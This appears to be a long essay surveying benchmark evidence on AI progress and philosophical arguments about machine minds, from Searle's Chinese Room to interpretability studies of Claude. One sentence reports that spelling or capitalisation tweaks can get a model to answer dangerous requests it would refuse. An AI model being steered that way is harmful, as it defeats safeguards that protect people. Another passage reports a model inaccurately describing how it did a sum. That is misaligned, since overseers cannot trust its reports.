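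There is some reason to be cautious about the score because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions. But models have also solved problems that had no known solution to copy. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks dating from the 1970s.

Training probably explains much of the progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), learning from rewards works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research question. FrontierMath doesn't test that ability because it supplies the questions.

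### The length of a job

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which this chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

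The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the tasks in METR's measure came only from programming and AI research. The human completion times also depend on who does the work, since a specialist may be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

By spring 2026, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

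Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Marking both tasks depends on human judgment, so the results are less exact than the time horizons, but they cover an important part of research that the original test left out.

### A profile of ten abilities

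*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It aims to cover the whole range of human cognition by dividing it into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. These include mathematics, working memory, speed, and the processing of sights and sounds. The division follows a theory that psychologists developed from people's scores on many different tests.

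GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 90 per cent in total and still completely lack an ability that most jobs require. The choice of abilities reflects how skills go together in people, and they may go together differently in machines. The scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but the zero for long-term memory still points to a real weakness.

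### Combining familiar ideas in new ways

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poorly suited to explaining thought. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". We would expect this if the mind builds thoughts out of symbols, because the same symbols and rule of combination produce both. A network doesn't guarantee this, since someone could build one that handled the first sentence but failed on the second. They added that a network that did guarantee it might just be a symbol system built out of artificial neurons.

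That would be enough for premise 4, because such a system would still be an arrangement of simple components. The argument counts against the premise only if networks can't learn to combine ideas in practice.

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a simple example of a network failing to generalize as a person would. In it, someone trains a network to copy binary numbers but shows it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person who has seen 0010 copied as 0010, and 0110 as 0110, will copy 0111 correctly. In a simple network, each output digit has its own weights, so what the network learns about copying the other digits doesn't carry over to the last one. The weights for the last digit have only ever had to produce 0, so the network turns 0111 into 0110.

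Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, accept that newer designs do not solve this problem by themselves. But they point out that large language models now combine ideas that rarely occur together, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

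Griffiths and colleagues also think critics have held networks to a standard that people don't meet. Many people accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true. Language models make similar mistakes.

Size explains part of the improvement, but there is good evidence that training can produce it in a small network. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught people a few words of an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, and others for operations such as "repeat three times". People then had to interpret new combinations, and got about 81 per cent right. A transformer with only about 1.4 million parameters did as well. Lake and Baroni had trained it on many such languages, with different word meanings each time, so it had to learn how to combine words rather than memorise what they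 meant. It still failed on some tests that needed longer outputs than those in its training.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a good test score always reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested people and language models on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" When they put the alphabet in an unfamiliar order, the models did much worse, while people did nearly as well as before. Taylor Webb and colleagues then found that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles if it could write and run programs to count positions in the new alphabet. They concluded that GPT-4's difficulty was with counting rather than analogy, although people had solved the puzzles without such a tool.

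This gap has narrowed but not closed. Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation or spelling can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

### Learning from few examples

Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person needs to hear or read 10 million to 100 million words to learn language, while a large language model is trained on trillions. Networks trained on only as much text as a person needs are much less capable. Training on more data has therefore compensated for poor learning without removing its cause.

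Every learner has to start with assumptions, and these affect how much evidence it needs. Babies seem to start with useful ones, such as that objects keep existing as they move, so they can rule out many possibilities without evidence. Evolution had a very long time to provide those assumptions, so comparing babies with an untrained network is somewhat unfair.

Current language models learn slowly during training, but once trained they can quickly pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions. This kind of learning has become good enough that Astra used about half as many actions on ARC-AGI-3 as the typical successful human player.

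For weak equivalence, it doesn't matter how much text a machine needed to learn an ability. Needing a lot of text is a problem mainly for abilities that have left few records, such as the skills of a craft with a dozen practitioners.

### Continuing to learn after training

A model doesn't retain what it learns from its instructions after a conversation ends, because companies normally stop changing its parameters before release. They could keep training it, but networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The same parameters serve many purposes, so a change that reduces errors on a new task may increase errors on older ones. Engineers reduce this problem by mixing old examples with new ones, but each update then requires more computation.

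A solution that takes fewer resources is to let the model keep notes and read them later. With notes alone, Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It came close to 100 per cent only when the harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning and condensed the record. Notes also work better for facts than for skills, just as a violin student can write down a teacher's advice but still has to practise.

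Some developers have tried updating a model's parameters as it plays. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from May 2026 that carried learned weights from one game to the next and scored 63.1 per cent. ARC Prize has not verified that score, and the developer used the public games, which anyone can study in advance. The score was still far above those of leading models at the time without such help.

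Nobody has shown that making models larger lets them keep learning after training. A larger model can read a longer set of notes, but its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. To learn a job over several years, as people do, an assistant would probably need a new way to learn or a way to retrain with much less computing.

### Acting in the physical world

Hans Moravec expected hand-eye coordination to be among the last human abilities that machines would match, and the evidence so far supports him. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised driving that a learner needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have driven, plus billions more in simulation. If the learner averages 30 miles an hour, Waymo's system has had more than 100,000 times as much practice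 on real roads.

The practice has improved Waymo's driving system. The company's own studies, which cover the cities where it operates, find fewer injuries per mile than with human drivers. But the system can only drive, while a person learning to drive can also cook and write an essay.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a good model of how the world works. He wants machines to learn one by watching, and to use it to predict the results of possible actions. His design turns each scene in a video into a shorter description and predicts the next description. It doesn't predict every pixel, because most details, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, are unpredictable and irrelevant.

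In 2025 Meta tried this design on robots, training a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The system successfully picked up and placed objects it had not seen before in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That so little robot data was enough is encouraging for LeCun's design. But the system also depended on a huge amount of video, so the result is hardly evidence against scaling up in general.

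### Reliability

At its 50 per cent time horizon, a model fails half the time. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in Marcus's newsletter, argues that a model that fails this often can be very useful to someone who checks its work, but disastrous if its answers go straight to customers.

A simple formula shows how much difference this makes. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, a quarter of the 16 hours given for 50 per cent. The following curve fits both figures, where h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of the task:

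chance of success = h / (h + t)

If the curve kept this shape, the model would reach a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9 per cent on tasks of about one minute. METR's data are too sparse to confirm such high rates, so these figures are rough.

AI agents seem to do worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. For Google's agents, the figure is nine minutes. He finds that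 forecasts based on benchmark scores give a task length more than 30 times as long.

The kind of work limits OpenAI's agents more than its length does. The agents can do a third of the jobs that take most of a day, yet they often fail at half-hour jobs. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored the training of a model, but only 25 per cent when they wrote the code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

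Results outside research also vary. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI failed at more than 95 per cent of freelance projects, though newer models probably do better. OpenAI has since made a test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals, with marking rules that ordinary users helped write. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent for a model from December 2025. OpenAI was testing its own products, so the results need independent confirmation, but the improvement is large.

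More capable models are not always more reliable. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Google's model and Astra got the same overall score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but that Google's model had a "hallucination rate" of 15 per cent and Astra's was 54 per cent. The rate is not a share of all questions. It covers only those a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The two rates probably differ because of how the models' makers trained them.

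It remains unclear whether the newest models match human abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to understand what the user wanted. His view is based partly on early reactions from other users.

### Who expects current methods to be enough

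Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the point when general intelligence arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could surpass almost everyone at almost everything soon after 2027. People who agree with them mostly rely on trends. Models have kept improving, they have passed within months tests that seemed likely to take years, and they can now help build their successors.

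METR's review of Anthropic's records, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some independent support for this last point. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that abilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the faster progress.

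"Current methods" now include training with rewards, long reasoning and tools, all of which have changed a lot since 2020. So this is not a claim that more components alone are enough.

The best-known doubters disagree about what is missing. LeCun says that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI, because they lack a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever thinks that models generalise much worse than people do. He calls 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" that has given way to a new age of research, "just with big computers". Astra's quick learning in unfamiliar games is some evidence against his view of how models generalise, although those games are much simpler than the work he has in mind.

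Richard Sutton has doubts about language models, even though many people treat his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for making them larger. He wants machines to discover things for themselves, and he thinks language models mostly imitate what people have written. He would have a machine pursue goals, see what happens and keep learning from the results. Training with rewards partly does this, but it normally stops before the public uses the model.

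Marcus thinks that networks need explicit symbols and rules, and he counts a language model that writes and runs a program as the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. For example, when Astra played games in one setup that let it run its own code, it wrote separate programs for finding a way through a maze, fighting guards and predicting patrol routes. Marcus can fairly say that the symbols helped, but his opponents can reply that a network wrote them. Mitchell, by contrast, mainly questions whether the tests support the conclusions people draw from them.

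Both sides have money at stake. Brockman and Amodei sell large language models, while LeCun and Sutskever have started companies to develop alternatives.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They answered before almost all the results described here. Those results don't prove the majority wrong, because some of the gains came from new training methods and better memory, which the respondents may not have counted as scaling up.

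Sarma and colleagues describe a larger survey, carried out in 2023 and published in October 2025. The median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. For the full automation of all occupations, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time businesses take to adopt new technology, but the organisers told respondents to consider only what would be feasible. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

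## Whether matching human abilities means having a mind

If a future machine matched people on every kind of task, including those today's models do badly, that would be weak equivalence. The four premises set out at the start support only that conclusion. Matching people on every task would leave open whether the machine understood anything it said and whether it worked the way a person does.

### Leibniz's mill

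In his *Monadology* of 1714, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged so that a person could walk inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, not to a machine.

Some argue that a machine cannot think because none of its parts can. The usual answer is that this commits the fallacy of composition, since thinking may belong to the organisation of the parts. For example, four NAND gates can together compute XOR, although none of them computes it alone.

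Leibniz has a stronger point, though. The visitor to the XOR circuit can trace the wires, fill in the table and prove that the circuit must compute XOR. Nobody can yet do this for perception by taking a description of a brain's parts and deriving that its owner sees a tree. People who believe machines can think therefore still need to explain how unthinking parts produce thinking.

### Dividing a mind into simpler workers

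Marvin Minsky tried to provide one in *The Society of Mind* (1986). His agents are tiny mindless processes, far simpler than the language-model agents of today. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks:

- **Builder** switches on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on one more block, and End decides when the tower is high enough.
- **Add** switches on Find, Get and Put.
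- **Find** uses See to locate a spare block. **Get** uses Move and Grasp to pick it up, and **Put** uses Move and Release to place it on the tower.

Grasp only closes the hand. Builder only turns other agents on and off, so even Builder doesn't understand what a tower is. The skill lies in which agents exist and which ones turn on which others.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett, in the 1970s, and William Lycan, in the 1980s, defended this way of explaining minds in general. An old objection is that if we explain sight by saying that a little person in the head watches a picture of the world, we still have to explain how the little person sees. Dennett replied that this is not a problem if each little person is stupider than the one whose work he helps to explain. A theorist can divide the mind into a committee of specialists, divide each specialist into a team of duller ones, and so on until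 the workers only have to say yes or no when asked, which a switch can do. Lycan added that there is no single level at which the mind stops and the machinery begins, since a neuron is itself a team of smaller parts with their own jobs.

Such a division explains cognition only if each worker's job needs less intelligence than the job it contributes to, and the description is exact enough for somebody to build a working version. A chart with an arrow from a box marked "understand the question" to a box marked "think of the answer" only redescribes answering a question. Most of the workers in Minsky's example meet these conditions, but See doesn't. Telling a block from its shadow, or noticing that a block is already part of the tower, is harder than everything else on the list. Minsky knew this from trying to get a robot arm and a camera to build with children's blocks. See also has to be divided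 into simpler jobs, and for a long time nobody could do that well.

Trained networks now do what See has to do. Engineers know exactly what the lowest-level components do, because it is all multiplication and addition, and they can observe what the whole network does. But they mostly lack an account of the levels in between, which would explain how the components produce that behavior.

In the essay *Are People Machines?*, Minsky also suggests why the idea that people are machines strikes people as ridiculous. He says our intuitions about computers come from the machines of the 1940s, which had only thousands of parts, while a brain has billions of cells. He compares us to a visitor from Mars who came to Earth a billion years ago and judged the future of life here from clumps of cells that couldn't yet crawl. Like a similar argument Turing made in 1950, this undermines the doubters' intuition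 but doesn't show that any particular large machine thinks.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes the best-known argument that matching human abilities would not be enough for having a mind. Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it. The story never says this, but the program had general information about restaurants that let it answer.

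Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People pass him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

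1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whatever runs that program understands Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program.
3. Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough, and since he could have followed any other program in the same way, no program is enough.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle later restated his Chinese room argument without the room. He argued that programs are purely formal, so they handle symbols only by their shape, while minds have contents, because thoughts are about something. Since form alone doesn't guarantee content, he concluded that a program alone cannot be a mind.

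Searle grants weak equivalence by supposing that the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also says that machines can obviously think, because our brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he denies the fifth premise, that performing the right computation is enough to have a mind.

The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of what runs the program, like the processor in a computer. The whole system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his working notes, and it may understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, he argues, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

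This rejoinder assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system inside that person can understand it. That inference from a whole to its parts isn't safe. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console can load a cartridge that the laptop's own operating system cannot read, even though everything the console does happens inside the laptop. Searle considers the possibility that he would contain two systems, one for each language. He says the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is what Searle himself knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is about whether the system knows any more than he does.

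Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question too, and he has a point. Its supporters' only evidence that the system understands Chinese is that it gives good answers, and the original question was whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

Another reply replaces Schank's program with one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining that the man in the room opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. If he is right, even a perfect emulation of a brain would have no mind.

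Searle doesn't object to simulating thought as a research method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares this to simulating the weather. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds, because adding consists of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by a suitable route. Reasoning and planning seem more like adding than like rain, since a chess program said only to simulate planning can still win the game. Understanding is the difficult case because people disagree about whether it is anything more than such abilities.

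Searle never identifies the causal powers that matter. He calls it an empirical question, like whether some other chemistry could carry out photosynthesis. In a commentary published with the paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pressed him on this with a case in which chips that pass on exactly the same signals replace someone's neurons one at a time. The patient would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to think of any observation that would show when the meaning had gone, although this doesn't make Searle's view contradictory.

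### Demonstrations that are too slow or too small

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that the Chinese room misleads people because it is so slow. In *Could a machine think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) compared the Chinese room argument to a bad argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could wave a magnet in a dark room, see no light, and conclude that electromagnetic waves cannot be light.

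The critic would be producing electromagnetic waves. If he moves the magnet back and forth three times a second, each wave is about 100,000 kilometres long. Visible light needs roughly 6 × 10^14 cycles a second, about 200 trillion times his rate, so the room stays dark even though the theory is correct.

We can do a similar calculation for the Chinese Room. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without sleeping, the man in the room would take about 4,400 years to produce one token. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, he would need 32 million years to work through one second of its activity. Most readers probably imagine him using a rulebook for a few hours, and it isn't clear that their intuitions apply on this scale.

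Searle and the Churchlands argued the two sides in the same 1990 issue of Scientific American. Searle called the Chinese room "a simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI. He rejected the comparison with light because light has physical causes and effects, while symbols as such have none. His opponents can answer that a running program is also a physical process. A different weakness of the analogy is that physicists could calculate from Maxwell's equations that faster waves would behave like light, but nobody has equations showing that a faster or larger room would understand Chinese. The Churchlands give us a reason to distrust our sense that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they don't show that this sense is wrong.

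In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block used a crowd instead of a single person to attack functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. He explains the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its resting state, a five-cent coin only moves it to a second state, where another five cents makes it release a Coke and return to rest. A table of these rules defines both states completely, whether the machine contains cogs or chips. Nobody thinks that a Coke machine wants anything, but a functionalist may think that a vastly larger table of the same kind could capture what wanting is.

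Block then imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show which signals are coming from the senses. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Together the men carry out the table that describes you. In a more practical version, which appears separately as *The China Brain*, a billion people in China run an artificial body by two-way radio for an hour. Block thinks it very doubtful that this system would have a mind, and especially doubtful that it could feel pain.

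The number of people needed depends on what each person does. One person per neuron would take 86 billion people, about ten times the number alive. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports the Churchlands' reply that assigning one person to each line of the table would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, which is about the number of different patterns that 100 million on-off cells can form. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd that large.

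The version with one person per neuron is easier to imagine, but slow. By Carlsmith's figures, a neuron receives between 100 and 10,000 signals a second. If each person could handle one radio call a second, an hour of thought would take between about four days and fourteen months.

Block's example is a stronger objection to functionalism about feeling than to functionalism about cognition. Saying that an organised nation has a headache seems odd, but saying that it remembers things or makes plans doesn't seem absurd. Block also raises a more general dilemma. If a definition of mind is loose enough to include intelligent Martians whose insides are quite different from ours, it may also include the nation. If it excludes the nation by requiring something like human nerve tissue, it will exclude the Martians too. He calls the first mistake liberalism and the second chauvinism, and argues that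 functionalism cannot avoid both.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Block points out elsewhere that the same arm movements can be a throw or part of a dance to shake off ants, depending on what causes them. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* makes a similar argument about whole conversations, and this argument concerns intelligence rather than feeling.

Block argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He considers every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many words. He imagines a large team of programmers picking out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what a particular person would say, and recording them on tape. When a questioner types a remark, the machine finds a recorded conversation that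 begins with it and types out the next line. After the questioner's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

Block's machine would pass an hour's imitation game, but he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are excellent, but they aren't evidence of that person's skill at chess. Whether a system is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its answers.

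An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible conversations 500 words long is

50,000^500 ≈ 10^2349.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a table with one atom per entry could cover conversations of only 17 words. Block's rough estimate for a one-hour test is still 10^1500, even though it leaves out nonsense and counts only meaningful sentences. He suggests saving space by using Basic English, which has 850 words, and by storing a branching tree with a single reply to each possible remark. If the questioner contributes 250 of the 500 words, these changes reduce the number of branches to about 10^732.

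Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking claims to define intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. This seems right, since anyone who defines intelligence by outputs alone has to call the machine intelligent or give up the definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent.

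The impossibility of building such a lookup table matters much more when someone is judging a real machine. A language model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it cannot store an answer for every conversation. If it does well on a long and varied test, it must be working out most of its replies from something far more compact than a list. Good answers from a machine of limited size are therefore decent evidence that it does more than look up replies. Block would say that anyone who reasons this way has conceded his point, because they are no longer judging by outputs alone.

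Smaller lookup tables are still a worry. Block suggests that a machine could do as well as most people with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. A model may also have memorised the answers to a particular test. One way to check is to change the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, as Mitchell and Lewis did with their unfamiliar alphabet.

Block also imagines a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and he thinks it would not be intelligent either. His argument about the table doesn't require this claim, which is harder to accept because the table reproduces only the results of thinking, while the particle simulation contains a counterpart of every step you go through. If intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, this counts in the simulation's favour, because it produces them in much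 the way you do.

### Whether models work as people do

Strong equivalence is easier to investigate than understanding, because it concerns steps and representations that researchers can look for. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. His example was a cash register:

| Level | What it describes | In a cash register |
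|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system computes, and why | Addition, because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods |
| Algorithmic | How it represents things, and by what steps it works | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps | Cogs or transistors |

Weak equivalence requires a match only at the computational level, while strong equivalence also requires one at the algorithmic level. Neither requires the same hardware. Rothschild deliberately stays at the computational level when he treats AI as a provisional model of human learning. His reasons are that machines and people face similar learning problems, and that psychologists don't yet have a well-developed theory of how people solve them.

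A model can give the same answer as a person, and even the same explanation, while using a different method. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, another computed that its last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model generated a description of carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

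### Centaur

In July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and many colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on Centaur, a model built to imitate human choices. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote out every experiment as text. They then added a small set of parameters to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained those parameters to predict what each participant did next.

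In nearly every case, Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. Its average error, on the same logarithmic scale that language models use for tokens, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. This means it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, while the specialised models gave it about 57 per cent. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure. After training, its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than before, although the training had used no brain data.

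Critics disputed the claim that Centaur captures human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and Centaur repeated as many as 256. It also reported reaction times of a millisecond when prompted to, which no human could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A. Centaur often kept picking the answers that fitted the original task, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the data rather than on the instructions. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's when it had to generate a whole series of choices by itself.

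That last result shows that prediction can be a limited test. When Centaur predicts someone's next choice, it is given all of that person's earlier ones. People are fairly consistent, so a program could do well by continuing the pattern without anything like the person's reasoning. Binz and colleagues reasonably reply that psychologists can use a good predictor to see how much of human behaviour their theories have yet to explain. They did this themselves, looking for choices that Centaur predicted but an existing theory didn't, and then improving the theory. This makes Centaur a useful tool for studying how people think, but doesn't yet show that it thinks as they do.

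### A workspace inside a language model

Looking inside the models provides stronger evidence of a similarity in how they and people work. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly without our knowledge, such as those that keep us upright or recognise faces. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace", where any process can use it. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

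At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers wanted to know which parts of this list stood for things the model was in a position to say. They measured how a small change to the list at a middle layer would alter the list at the last layer, for the same token and for later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, they could then calculate

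word scores = W × J × h,

where h is the list at the middle layer and W is the model's usual table for turning its final list into a score for every token. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it happens to be about to say in one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

In one test, researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, but neither number was in the text it wrote.

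The researchers could also change these contents. They asked the model to think of a sport, found "soccer" in the lens, and swapped its pattern for that of "rugby". The model then named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of. In another experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French, gave "bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the old currency. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Writing in a language and reasoning about it seem to depend on different parts of what the model represents.

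Gurnee and colleagues divided the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The part inside the workspace, which the lens picks out, accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variation. Swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so only 5 per cent of the time. When the workspace was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complicated reasoning.

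The lens finds patterns that lead to words, so the patterns it finds were bound to affect what the model says. The important finding is that they also take part in silent reasoning, which the method didn't guarantee. The lens can miss concepts that take more than one token to write. Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the results on an open model, and *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another.

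Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory for the brain, assessed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) called it a landmark and were struck that training had produced a workspace nobody had designed. In one experiment they had suggested, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country other than the one described. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France if asked to, but it named France when it was supposed to avoid it about five times as often. People also need deliberate control to hold back an obvious answer.

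Dehaene and Naccache also list many differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers and loops only by writing another token. The brain probably has special long-range neurons for its workspace, whereas the model uses the same units for everything. People can hold three or four things in mind, and the model seems to hold about six ideas at once. In people, a faint stimulus either breaks through into awareness or doesn't. Later tests found a similar all-or-nothing switch when the model processed ambiguous text, but the two neuroscientists don't consider the matter settled.

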